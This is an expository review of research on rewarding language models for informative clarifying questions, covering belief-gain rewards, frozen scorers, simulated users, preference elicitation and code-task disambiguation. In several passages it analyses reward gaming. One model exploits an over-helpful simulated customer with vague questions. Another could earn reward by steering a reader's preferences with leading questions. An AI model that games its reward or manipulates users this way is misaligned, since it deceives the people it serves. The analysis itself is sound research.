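Two simple changes make the reward favor faster games. One is a small penalty for every turn, and the other is to discount later gains. Mazzaccara and colleagues' paper gives two versions of the fox game. If the question about a long tail splits the four mammals evenly and the discount factor is 0.9 per turn, the faster game scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The game with the needless question about mammals scores 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.54. Gains discounted in this way no longer have the form that Ng and his colleagues required, so they can change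 which policy is best, as intended here.

Many methods, including Delta-Belief-RL, avoid the cancellation by not adding the gains together. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a method for teaching models to request clarification. It also keeps each gain with the question that produced it and spreads only the final reward over the whole conversation. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rewards single questions and uses no outcome reward. Training can then become short-sighted again, because a question that sets up a better one gets credit only through the outcome, if at all.

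### Ignoring falls in belief

Delta-Belief-RL also counts every fall in belief as zero, so rises and falls no longer cancel. Suppose the probability of the target goes from 0.1 to 0.4, back to 0.1 and up to 0.4 again. The gains are 2, −2 and 2 bits, which add up to 2 bits. With the fall set to zero, the total is 4 bits. A model could therefore get more reward when its belief in the target falls and recovers than when it rises once and stays there.

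Replacing losses with zero also favours questions with erratic effects. If the answer to an irrelevant question raises the log-probability of the target by one bit half the time and lowers it by one bit otherwise, the average gain is zero, but the average reward would be half a bit. The change inflates the reward for sensible questions too. When one answer in ten is wrong, "Is it a bird?" has an average gain of 0.53 bits, but its average reward would be 0.76 bits.

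Delta-Belief-RL sets negative changes in belief to zero for a practical reason. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* compares five ways of handling changes in belief. The unmodified changes ranged from about −22 to 24, and the large values, many of them negative, overwhelmed the reward for winning and made training unstable. Squeezing all changes into a fixed range with a smooth curve removed too much of the difference between good and bad questions. Setting negative changes to zero gave the most stable training and the highest success. Rescaling the positive changes as well was slightly worse.

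Large positive values remain a problem, so the weight of the belief reward matters. At the chosen weight of 0.1, the largest change in belief adds 2.4, slightly more than the 2 given for a win. At 0.5 it would add 12, and training collapsed at this weight and above. Training at 0.05 was stable but less successful than at 0.1.

The penalty of 0.05 per turn limits the reward a model can get from a belief that falls and then recovers. A fall from 0.4 to 0.1 and the recovery take two turns, so the penalties total 0.10. The reward for the recovery is 0.14, which leaves a net gain of 0.04. The penalty was meant to shorten games, but it stabilised training more than any of the other added signals.

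As a compromise, Li and colleagues limit each gain to between −0.5 and 2.0, measured with natural logarithms, so a harmful exchange still lowers the total. For the swinging belief above, these limits would give a total of 2.27 instead of the true 1.39. The excess is 64%, compared with 100% when losses are counted as zero.

### A scorer that changes during training

The realised gain is the target's log-probability after the answer minus its log-probability before it, so the gain grows if the first is higher or the second is lower. When the model in training calculates its own reward, both values change as its parameters change. The same question and answer may therefore earn 0.5 bits early in training and 0.2 bits later.

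CIGAsk uses a frozen reference model instead, a copy that training doesn't update. If P₀ is the probability that this copy gives to the correct answer, the reward for a clarifying question is

gain = log P₀(correct answer | conversation) − log P₀(correct answer | conversation without the user's reply)

Li and colleagues tested whether freezing the copy matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B twice on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. Some of the questions leave out a necessary detail, such as the year. GPT-4o played the user. The two runs differed only in which model calculated the gain. The F1 score measures, from 0 to 1, how much the words of the final answer overlap with those of the correct one.

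| Scoring model | F1, all questions | F1 after asking the user | Asked when the question was unclear | Average reward, steps 1–100 | Average reward, steps 200–300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Model in training | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23% | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The model that scored itself asked less often and made poor use of the replies it got. It did worse than a version trained with no gain reward, which reached an F1 of 0.744, so the drifting reward seems to have hurt performance. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and the test doesn't show how the drift led to worse questions.

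Delta-Belief-RL and IGPO worked well without a frozen scorer. Deng and colleagues also let the model being trained calculate the reward, arguing that questions should reduce the uncertainty of the model that asks them. They tracked the two parts of the gain separately. The log-probability of the user's goal without the clarification fluctuated but did not fall, while the log-probability with the clarification exceeded it by a growing margin. The reward therefore did not increase simply because the model became less certain before the clarification.

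Using an older copy of the model as the scorer doesn't always help either. Delta-Belief-RL tested a copy that followed the model in training with a delay, and it was among the variants that trained worse because of large negative values. That variant kept the negative changes, so the result doesn't show how a delayed copy would perform without them. Because a frozen copy doesn't learn, it may undervalue the more complicated answers that the model learns to use, and so give too little credit to the questions that produced them.

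### Simulated users who help too much

The realised gain depends on the answer as much as the question, so it varies with who answers. Deng and colleagues found this when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to assist an AI customer-service agent. The small model could ask the customer a question whenever the agent had used a tool, such as a search of the order records. Its reward was IGPO's gain, with the customer's goal in place of the correct answer.

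In preliminary runs, the simulated customer responded to general questions by revealing the next part of the goal. The model soon settled on questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", which earned high rewards because the replies were informative. But the model had learned to rely on the customer volunteering information instead of working out what was missing, and this strategy failed in more complicated tasks.

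The researchers then trained the model with a stricter simulator, which answered vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked" and gave information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. They tested the model with the earlier, cooperative simulator, so that it could not score well merely by being used to an unhelpful customer.

One example shows the kind of question that the reward should favour. A customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay the difference with a gift card, but she hasn't mentioned the gift card. If the model asks her to confirm the size and colour, she repeats what she has already said, and the reward is −0.05. If it asks how she wants to pay, she gives the gift card number, and the reward is 0.65.

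Li and colleagues built similar rules into their simulator, which reveals only the detail the model asks for, keeps its replies under 20 words and responds to vague questions by asking what the model needs. In one case, a user wanted to know a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table had figures for two years. An untrained model asked for "more context", was told only that the question was about the operating loss carryforward, and gave the wrong number. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the right number.

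A simulator could also be too strict, because a model trained only with one that refuses open-ended questions might never learn to ask them. Such questions worked best in the guessing games of Hutson and colleagues, and some real customers would answer "Is there anything else?" with the missing detail. Whether vague questions are a mistake therefore depends on how people respond, which neither group tested.

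A simulator that replies incorrectly can also make good questions score badly. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with smaller simulators and kept the other settings the same. F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.783 with Qwen2.5-7B as the user, and to 0.677 with Qwen2.5-3B. In eight conversations that the researchers checked by hand, the 7B simulator always replied in line with what the user meant, while the 3B simulator did so once. When asked which expense it meant, for example, the 3B simulator named research and development, although the user meant selling and administrative costs. A wrong reply like this leads the scorer away from the correct answer, so a sensible question may earn a negative reward.

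### Answers that the model does not use

Even a truthful and specific answer is useless if the model ignores it. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* that ignoring answers can also prevent a model from learning to ask better questions. They trained models with an outcome reward alone and measured separately how informative the questions were and how well the models used the answers.

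One of their tasks was MediQ, the benchmark of simulated medical interviews, where they measured a question by the number of new clinical facts the patient revealed. In another task, the model had to estimate how much a user cares about each of several attributes by asking which of two items the user prefers. They counted a comparison as informative if each item was better in at least one of the chosen attributes, because the user's choice reveals nothing if one item is better in every respect.

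Qwen2.5-7B earned higher rewards on both tasks as training went on, but its questions became no more informative and sometimes less so. It got only slightly better at using the answers. Zou and colleagues call this *information self-locking*.

One explanation divides the model's behaviour into two parts. *Action selection* is the choice of questions, and *belief tracking* is the updating of beliefs after each answer. Suppose a model asks a patient about medicines and learns that he has taken isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, for six months. If the model overlooks this and gives the wrong final answer, the outcome reward makes it less likely to ask that question again, even though the question was useful. But if the model asks only useless questions, it gets no practice in using informative answers. Weakness in either part thus slows improvement in the other.

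To make this precise, Zou and colleagues define two quantities. I is the total rise in the probability of the correct hypothesis that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would expect from the answers to the model's questions. C is the expected sum of the rises in the model's own probability of the correct hypothesis. When both are small, a single training step with an outcome reward obeys, to a close approximation,

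improvement in I ≤ η α C

improvement in C ≤ η (β₁ I + β₂ C)

where η is the size of the step, and α, β₁ and β₂ are constants that depend on the task. If the model's belief tracking becomes ten times weaker, the most that its questions can improve in one step also becomes ten times smaller. If both I and C are close to zero, neither can grow quickly. The proof assumes reliable answers and that the harm from bad updates is the same whichever question the model asks. It shows that escape takes many steps, but not that it is impossible. C also counts only rises in belief, so it would overstate the ability of a model whose belief swings back and forth.

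One experiment supports the first inequality directly. The researchers kept the questions and answers fixed and had either the model itself or a more reliable method (a set of rules or a frontier model) update the beliefs. Games with more informative questions clearly earned higher rewards when the more reliable method updated the beliefs. The relationship was weak when the model did, so the outcome gave little training signal about which questions were better.

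Another experiment tested how much the model depends on the answers. Zou and colleagues replaced everything the MediQ patient said with "Unknown" and left the rest of the task unchanged. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Model | Normal answers | "Unknown" every time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After training on outcomes | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

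Training raised the score by about 20 points with normal answers and by 25 points without any. The whole improvement could thus have come from better use of the initial description of the patient, while the answers contributed less than before. The trained model also kept to its first judgement more often. (In the main results of the paper, the same kind of training reaches only 50.5%, so this test probably used a different run or setting.)

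A smaller loss can be harmless, because a better diagnostician may need fewer answers. But the trained model was still wrong in nearly two fifths of cases with normal answers, so it had reason to learn more from the patient. A rising score on an interactive task is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to ask useful questions.

If an information reward calculates the realised gain from the model's own beliefs, an excellent question earns nothing when the model fails to absorb the answer. A frozen scorer or an outside set of beliefs can still give the question a reward if it uses answers better than the model does. AR-BED, the method of Kriz and colleagues, has this advantage because GPT-5 supplies its answer probabilities.

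Zou and colleagues' own remedy, AREW, labels each step as good or bad. A question gets +1 if the user reveals something new and −1 if not. A belief update gets +1 if the model becomes more confident in the correct hypothesis and −1 if it becomes less confident. Steps that fit neither description get 0. The program leaves the outcome reward unchanged and adds a correction to the advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces each step:

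new advantage = old advantage + λu

For a good step, u is 1 divided by the number of good steps in the conversation. For a bad step, it is −1 divided by the number of bad steps. With one informative question and three useless ones, the corrections are 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3, before multiplying by λ. They always add up to zero, so a model can't increase its total by asking many easy questions that earn a good label, as it could with an ordinary bonus for every good question. But a conversation gets no correction if every step is bad, which is when correction is most needed.

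The table compares Qwen2.5-7B's test scores, in percent, under AREW and under PPO with the outcome reward alone. In the preference task, the model could ask about two or three attributes at a time. In the troubleshooting tasks, it had to find the cause of a user's technical problem.

| Task | Untrained | Outcome only | AREW, questions labelled | AREW, questions and updates labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
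| Preferences, two attributes | 15.0 | 24.0 | 46.0 | 49.3 |
| Preferences, three attributes | 10.0 | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
| MediQ | 39.0 | 50.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| Troubleshooting, easy | 24.3 | 37.3 | 43.7 | 41.0 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 13.3 | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |

Labelling the questions helped on every task. It also improved the use of answers, as expected from the two-part analysis. Labelling the updates as well improved results further on all but one of these tasks. The largest improvement, 62 points, was in an artificial game with a rule-based user. On MediQ, where a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model played the patient, AREW added about 11 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the MediQ score from 63.5% to 70.8%.

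AREW also helped in the telecom part of τ²-Bench, where a model can solve a customer's problem with its own tools or by telling the customer what to do. Ordinary training taught a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to increasingly leave repairs to the customer, which solved only some of the tasks. With AREW, the model kept using its own tools, and its average reward after 70 training steps was 0.50, compared with 0.20 under ordinary training.

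In theory, imperfect labels help whenever they are right more than half the time, with the most important steps counted more heavily. Zou and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the labels at random. In the preference task with three attributes, the score fell from 80.3% to 40.0% when they reversed 10% of the labels, but only to 65.0% when they reversed 20%. With half reversed, the labels carry no information, yet the model still scored 30.3%, compared with 18.3% without AREW. Scores on this task evidently vary by ten points or more between runs, so the smaller differences between methods are uncertain.

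## Can the reward teach a model to learn what people prefer?

A person's taste is harder to specify than the hidden word in twenty questions, which a program can check every guess against. Nobody can list all the tastes that someone looking for a film might have. She may also rank the same two films differently on another day. Several descriptions may fit her equally well. For example, "enjoys slow family dramas" and "finds action films dull" could lead to the same recommendations. Zou and colleagues avoided these problems in their preference task by giving a rule-based user exact numbers for each attribute. To calculate EIG with real people, a program's designers must first decide how to represent a taste and how to predict the answers of someone who has it.

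### Comparisons that people can answer

Robotics researchers worked on this problem before they had capable language models. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, wanted a program to learn how a person would like an autonomous car to drive. Most people find it hard to give a manoeuvre a score, so the program shows two possible movements and the person chooses one. In this field, a *reward function* is a formula for how much the person likes each movement. The program has to discover it, whereas designers choose the rewards used in training. The formula adds up features of the movement, such as its speed or its distance from obstacles:

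R(movement) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

Each possible set of weights is a hypothesis. There are infinitely many, so the program works with a random sample.

People don't always choose the option they like better, especially when the two are close. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use a common formula for such choices:

P(choose A over B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

where σ is the same function as in the formula for DPO. Two equally good options each have a 50% chance. If A is better by 2, the person chooses it 88% of the time. After each choice, the program updates the probabilities of the hypotheses by Bayes' rule.

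Sadigh and colleagues' program picks the comparison that should remove the largest volume of hypotheses. Let p̄ be the probability that the person will choose A, averaged over the hypotheses. If she does choose A, every hypothesis keeps a share of its weight equal to the probability it gave to that choice, so the total weight falls from 1 to p̄. The expected amount removed is therefore

volume removed = p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

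The program learned driving preferences faster with this method than with methods that didn't choose their comparisons actively. Golovin and Krause's guarantee for greedy choice also applies to the criterion when answers are reliable.

When answers are noisy, the formula is flawed because it includes only the average p̄, not how sure the person would be. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that could move at any speed up to 10 metres per second. To split the possibilities in half, the program might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but she couldn't tell the two apart.

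To see how the two criteria differ, suppose the person's ideal speed is equally likely to be 2, 4, 6 or 8 metres per second, and her reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the ideal.

| Speeds compared | Chance of choosing the second, for ideals of 2, 4, 6 and 8 | Volume removed | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 45%, 45%, 55%, 55% | 0.50 | 0.01 bits |
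| 3 and 7 | 2%, 12%, 88%, 98% | 0.50 | 0.67 bits |
| 1 and 5 | 12%, 88%, 98%, 98% | 0.38 | 0.50 bits |

The first three comparisons remove the same volume, although only the third is informative. Volume removal even ranks a choice between two identical speeds above the last comparison, which yields half a bit of information. EIG avoids this mistake by subtracting the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the person's ideal speed were known. That uncertainty is 0.99 bits for 4.9 against 5.1 but only 0.33 bits for 3 against 7.

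Bıyık and colleagues prove that a comparison between identical options always gets the maximum score for volume removal. They think the method works in practice because the search for the best comparison usually gets stuck at another, more useful one.

In tests with simulated people, EIG recovered the weights faster in all four environments. The researchers also recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into baskets, and 12 for a task with a real robot reaching past obstacles. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by each criterion, without knowing which was which. Participants found the EIG questions easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the movement the program learned from their answers to those questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* reported the same advantage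 in 2020, but its user study followed such a similar procedure that it may not be independent confirmation.

EIG identifies easy questions only if the choice formula accurately describes how people choose. Someone who can't judge speeds at all would find comparing 3 with 7 as hard as comparing 4.9 with 5.1, but the program would still predict a clear answer to the first question.

### Interviews by language models

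A robot's designers can list the features that matter, but it is difficult to list the features that explain a person's taste in news articles. Someone who likes articles about tennis might follow the professional circuit or want to improve her own serve. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people to learn their preferences, a method they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). The model writes examples for the person to judge, asks yes/no questions or asks open-ended questions. It chooses what to ask based on a prompt and the conversation so far, without calculating EIG.

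The study had 388 participants and covered three topics: which online articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept as valid. Each participant spent five minutes on the interview or on another way of stating preferences, such as writing a paragraph about them. The participants and GPT-4 then separately judged new cases. Li and colleagues measured the probability GPT-4 gave to each participant's judgement, and how quickly that probability rose during the five minutes.

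The model often learned more from the interviews than from the participants' written descriptions or labelled examples, and participants generally found the interviews no more tiring. GATE thus showed that a language model can learn real people's preferences by asking them questions. It left open whether the model could learn faster by choosing its questions more carefully.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) combines GPT-4 with the calculation from robotics. In its method, OPEN, GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. A separate program represents a reader's taste as one weight per feature. Each question asks the reader to choose between two kinds of article, each defined by two features, so there are 45 kinds and 990 possible pairs. The program finds the pair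 with the highest EIG, and GPT-4 turns it into an ordinary question with two made-up example articles. The program predicts the reader's choice with the formula Bıyık and colleagues used, and updates its sample of possible tastes after each answer.

About 40 people took part in each version of the experiment. After five minutes of questions, they chose one article from each of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. Handa and colleagues scored each method by how much, and how early in the conversation, its predictions of these choices improved.

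Two of their comparisons with real people show that the calculation helped both in choosing questions and in using the answers. When the program made the predictions, pairs chosen by EIG led to better predictions than pairs chosen by GPT-4. When the questions were the same, the program predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from reading the conversation.

Part of this success depends on a narrow definition of taste. Someone who reads only articles by a favourite journalist has a simple preference, but OPEN can't represent it unless GPT-4 lists the author as a feature. It also assumes that each feature adds to or subtracts from a reader's interest independently, so it can't describe a reader who likes politics and humour separately but dislikes political humour.

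### Tastes written as paragraphs

In Choudhury and colleagues' film study, each hypothesis was a paragraph about a person's taste. They took the ratings of 200 real users from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and had OpenAI's o3 write a paragraph about what each user liked and disliked. A language model then played each user, with that user's paragraph as the hidden target. The questioner could ask five multiple-choice questions, each with "none of the above" as the last option. After every answer, the questioner recommended ten films, and the model playing the user rated each from 1 to 5.

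For film preferences, BED-LLM, which chooses questions by EIG, worked with at least five possible profiles and eight candidate questions per turn, fewer than in the guessing games. The model also wrote the questions without being shown the profiles. A list of animals helps a model write questions that divide the list, but film profiles overlap, so a question that separates five of them may only pick up accidental differences in wording.

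The films that BED-LLM recommended got higher ratings than those from plain prompting. The improvement was clearest when the questioner and the user came from different model families, which is closer to questioning real users. Plain prompting came closer to BED-LLM than it did in twenty questions, probably because most people can say something useful about their taste in reply to almost any sensible question about films.

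Choosing questions by answer entropy alone did not improve on prompting. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking a film viewer about ice cream. As with the two nearly equal robot speeds, the answer is hard to predict but doesn't help with film recommendations.

Two profiles can describe the same taste in different words. This doesn't distort BED-LLM's estimates, because the method measures uncertainty about the answers. If two profiles lead to the same answers, distinguishing them adds nothing to a question's expected information gain.

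*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025), which Choudhury and colleagues discuss, avoids descriptions by defining the hidden target as a person's answers to a fixed series of multiple-choice questions. A language model trained on earlier people's answers predicts the person's missing answers, and a question is informative if its answer makes the others more predictable. Researchers don't have to decide what a taste is, but they need a collection of past answers, which BED-LLM doesn't require.

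The film results are less certain than those of OPEN because the same model played the user and rated the films. A high rating means that this model judged a film to fit o3's paragraph, and the MovieLens users never saw the recommendations.

### Training on good final responses

BED-LLM and OPEN choose better questions without changing the language model. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained the questioner itself. They collected 550 everyday requests, such as which wine goes with steak or how to prepare for a job interview, and had GPT-4 invent 110 people with detailed life stories. For each of the 25,500 request-person pairs they used, GPT-4 read the life story and wrote a target response suited to that person. The questioner, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, doesn't see the life story or the target.

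Training proceeds in rounds. For every request and person, the questioner holds ten conversations of up to three questions with a simulated user, played by Mistral's larger Mixtral model. The program keeps the conversation with the highest value of

score = log P₀(target response | request, conversation)

where P₀ is the probability given by the original, untrained questioner. It then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model on the questions from these conversations. The next round uses the trained copy to hold new conversations.

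The realised information gain from a whole conversation is its score minus log P₀(target response | request). The subtracted term is the same for all ten conversations, so the conversation with the highest score also has the highest gain, as measured by a frozen reference model. STaR-GATE uses this gain only to pick the best of the ten conversations. It doesn't score single questions, so a useless question stays in the training data if the rest of its conversation was good enough to be picked.

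Fine-tuning on questions alone made the model worse, because it learned to keep asking questions and lost the ability to respond to the request. Andukuri and colleagues therefore also trained it on its own final responses after the selected conversations. When they used GPT-4's target responses instead, the model began to invent personal details, because those responses mention facts that the user never revealed in the conversation.

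GPT-4 compared the trained model's final responses with the original model's and chose the one that suited the person better. Each percentage in the first three rows comes from about 300 comparisons involving new requests and new people, so its standard error is almost three percentage points.

| Simulated user and writer of the response | Best win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Mixtral, as in training; trained model writes | 72% after two rounds |
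| Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model; trained model writes | 65% after two rounds |
| Google's Gemma 7B; trained model writes | 62% after one round |
| Trained model asks, but original model writes | 57% after two rounds |

The last row shows the effect of the questions apart from the model's use of the answers. When the original model wrote the response from the trained model's conversation, most of the advantage disappeared, and after a third round the win rate was back at 50%. Much of the 72% seems to come from learning to use what the user said. Better questions may still have been necessary, but the original model gained little from them. Zou and colleagues found a similar dependence between asking questions and tracking beliefs.

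Andukuri and colleagues also tested whether the questions uncovered anything personal. They replaced the user's answers with those of a different invented person and measured the probability of the target response again. The probability still rose from round to round, but it stayed much lower than with the right person's answers. Some of the improvement in the score therefore came from information that would suit many people.

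The targets may reward questions about personal details that do little to improve the advice. One of the invented people, Zara, is an astrophysicist who works in the Andes, loves sailing and receives mysterious letters. GPT-4's target response on preparing for a job interview mentions both the sailing and the letters. A question about her hobbies would make that response more likely but would hardly improve the advice. GPT-4 also judged the final comparison, so it may have favoured the style of personalisation it had written into the targets.

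However, the method doesn't always need a stronger model. When Andukuri and colleagues used Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the questioner, the user and the writer of the targets, it beat its original version 65% of the time after one round. With GPT-4 writing the targets, it won 66% of the time.

### From guessing words to giving advice

A model might also learn to ask about preferences without being trained to do so. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina and colleagues tested Delta-Belief-RL on the STaR-GATE task with models trained only on the game Twenty Questions. They wrote 1,000 new test cases with new people and fixed bugs in the original program that had leaked information into the prompts. The questioner had three turns, and DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user and graded the final response from 1 to 10.

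Both sizes of the Delta-Belief-RL model scored up to 15% higher than the versions trained by imitation or with StarPO. The models were trained on a game of yes/no questions about common nouns, but here they had to ask open-ended questions about a person's life. The improvement suggests that some of what they learned was not specific to the game.

In one published test case, Keshav, a fictional taxidermist in Mumbai with an irregular income, wants help with a budget. The 4-billion-parameter Delta-Belief-RL model asked about his income and expenses, then his goals for the next year or two, and then how much he could save each month. The StarPO model asked whether his goal was long-term or short-term, whether it was about retirement and whether it was about insurance. The prompt had told both models to ask open-ended questions, but the StarPO model still asked questions partly in the style of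 twenty questions. Some of the gap in scores could therefore reflect how well each model followed instructions after training rather than how well it judged what it needed to know.

Keshav's case also shows how hard it is to grade personal advice. The StarPO model found out that he is secretive and suggested a paper ledger instead of an app. The Delta-Belief-RL model gave sounder general advice about saving a share of each payment, but took less account of his wish for privacy. A grader could reasonably prefer either response.

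### Preferences that form during the questions

All of these methods assume that preferences exist before the first question, but people may work out what they want while they answer. Li and colleagues note that users "lack perfect introspection", and participants in their study said that the interviews raised considerations they hadn't thought of. If a question makes a reader realise that she cares about local news, she then reports a preference that the question helped to create.

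Expected information gain (EIG) doesn't account for questions that change what a person prefers. Choudhury and colleagues point out that the belief about the target must not depend on which question comes next. That holds for a hidden animal and for a simulated user whose life story never changes. A model that trains only with such users can learn neither to steer them nor to avoid steering real people.

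Training with real people could make steering profitable. Suppose a reader has no preference between science and politics, and the reward is the rise in the log-probability of the article she later chooses. A neutral question leaves her choice a coin toss, so it earns nothing. A leading question, such as "You'd find science more interesting, wouldn't you?", might make her choose science 90% of the time. If the model's prediction rises from 50% to 90%, the average gain is

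0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.53 bits

The model would get as much reward for influencing her as it would for asking a question that splits the possibilities evenly in the version of the animal game where one answer in ten is wrong.

One fix, used in CIGAsk, is to include the question in both of the probabilities that the reward compares and leave the person's answer out of one. A scoring model that accounts for the effect of the leading question would predict science at 90% even before the answer, so the steering would earn no reward. But this correction fails if the scoring model doesn't detect that the question is leading.

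Another reply treats unsettled preferences as noise. The choice formula gives each of two equally attractive options a 50% chance, so an arbitrary choice between them changes the belief only a little. In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues also allowed the answer "About equal", which reduced the number of wrong choices. Treating unsettled preferences as noise works for a person who wavers, but not for one whose taste changes permanently during the conversation. Before their user study, Bıyık and colleagues had participants rank the features to encourage consistent answers. The ranking may have revealed preferences the participants already had, or they may have formed those preferences while ranking.

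Researchers could also accept the change and aim for the preference that a person has after thinking about it. GATE and OPEN do this in effect, since participants judged the test cases after the interview. For someone choosing what to read, the later preference may well be the better guide. When it is acceptable to steal bread is a more delicate question, because carefully chosen examples could shift a person's moral view, and the model would then predict the shifted view accurately. Researchers could measure the shift by asking people to judge the same cases before and after the interview. They could also assign people at random to different sets of questions, to see whether the direction of the shift depended on what the model asked.

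## Can the reward teach a model to clarify an unclear task?

An unclear instruction also has several possible meanings, but they are often easier to write down than a person's taste. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a Python function that removes all elements occurring more than once from a list of numbers. Given [4, 4, 3, 5, 5], the function could keep one copy of each number and return [4, 3, 5], or it could delete every repeated number and return [3]. Each reading is a hypothesis, and an informative question distinguishes between them.

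### Separating candidate programs

In active task disambiguation, the model samples possible solutions and writes five candidate questions. A program works out which answer each solution implies for each question, then asks the user the question with the highest EIG. As in BED-LLM, all sampled solutions have equal weight, and the model needs no training.

When the task is to write code, the questions are test cases. An open question gives the user an input and asks what the output should be. A yes/no question also proposes an output and asks whether it is right. Running every candidate solution on the input produces the possible answers, so no language model has to predict them. Each solution always gives the same output for the same input, so EIG is the entropy of the answer, where each output's probability is the share of solutions that produce it.

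Suppose the model has written eight programs for the request about repeated numbers. Four keep the first copy of each number, one keeps the last copy, and three delete all copies of any repeated number. The table compares three possible inputs for an open question.

| Input | Output of the 4 programs that keep the first copy | Output of the program that keeps the last copy | Output of the 3 programs that delete | EIG |
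|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | 0 bits |
| [4, 4, 3, 5, 5] | [4, 3, 5] | [4, 3, 5] | [3] | 0.95 bits |
| [4, 3, 4] | [4, 3] | [3, 4] | [3] | 1.41 bits |

The last input is the best because it also reveals which copy the user wants to keep. If she answers [3], five of the eight programs fail the test and are discarded. The yes/no question "Should [4, 3, 4] give [4, 3]?" splits the programs four to four and yields one bit. It is less informative than the open question but easier to answer.

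Kobalczyk and colleagues tested the method on 48 simple programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark and 47 competition-level problems from the APPS benchmark. They left out problems the models could already solve almost every time. The table gives the percentage of the models' programs that passed the hidden tests after four questions. "Prompted" means the model wrote a single question each time, which was asked without calculating its EIG.

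| Model and benchmark | Before any question | Yes/no, prompted | Yes/no, highest EIG | Open, prompted | Open, highest EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, HumanEval | 44–47 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, HumanEval | 70–71 | 79.6 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, APPS | 31–33 | 62.4 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, APPS | 35–36 | 62.9 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 87.2 |

Choosing questions by EIG improved results by 8 to 15 points in three of the four rows. In the fourth, GPT-4o mini on HumanEval, the difference was within the margin of error. Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that calculating EIG helps stronger models less, but on APPS it helped GPT-4o mini more than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

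Two features of the test make the questions look more useful than they would be in practice. The correct program answered the questions, so the "user" always knew the right output, even for inputs that a person might need time to work out. Worked examples also help a model solve problems that were clear from the start, so not all of the improvement comes from resolving ambiguity.

The equal weights matter too. In an animal-guessing game, Kobalczyk and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0 to 10 by how high it ranked the correct animal. After ten questions, it scored 6.2 when all sampled animals had equal weight in the EIG calculation, 4.1 when they were weighted by the model's own probabilities, and 4.9 with plain prompting.

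The method cannot detect that a request is unclear or decide when to stop asking questions. Kobalczyk and colleagues suggest training a model on the questions the method selects, so that the model could ask good questions directly.

### A clarifier beside the agent

A customer's request to exchange a pair of shoes has no candidate programs to run, so Deng and colleagues use the realised gain, which requires only the customer's true goal. They trained their model on τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark used to test InfoPO. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline and uses tools to look up and change their records. Each customer starts with a vague request and gradually reveals the rest.

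The clarifier is a separate language model with 1.7 billion parameters. After each tool call, it reads the conversation and the tool's output, and either replies "NO" or asks the customer one question. The agent then continues with the answer in its history. The clarifier's reward is the resulting rise in the log-probability of the customer's goal, divided by the goal's length in tokens, as in IGPO. Before training, a language model rewrote the goals as plain sentences and removed descriptions of the customer's personality, which might have distracted such a small model.

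If the clarifier doesn't ask a question, the history stays the same, so the reward is zero. Training compares eight attempts at the same point in a conversation, and not asking counts as an attempt. In the sneaker exchange, not asking would therefore score higher than asking the customer to confirm the size and colour, but lower than asking how she wants to pay.

The zero reward for silence discourages needless questions only because language models are imperfect. For a questioner with ideal beliefs, an irrelevant answer would leave the probability of the goal unchanged, so a useless question would also earn zero. In practice, the extra text tends to make the clarifier slightly worse at predicting the goal, so the reward falls below zero. But any question with a positive gain, however small, earns more than silence because the reward doesn't account for the customer's time. In CIGAsk, Li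 and colleagues instead add a separate reward that depends on labels marking which requests are unclear.

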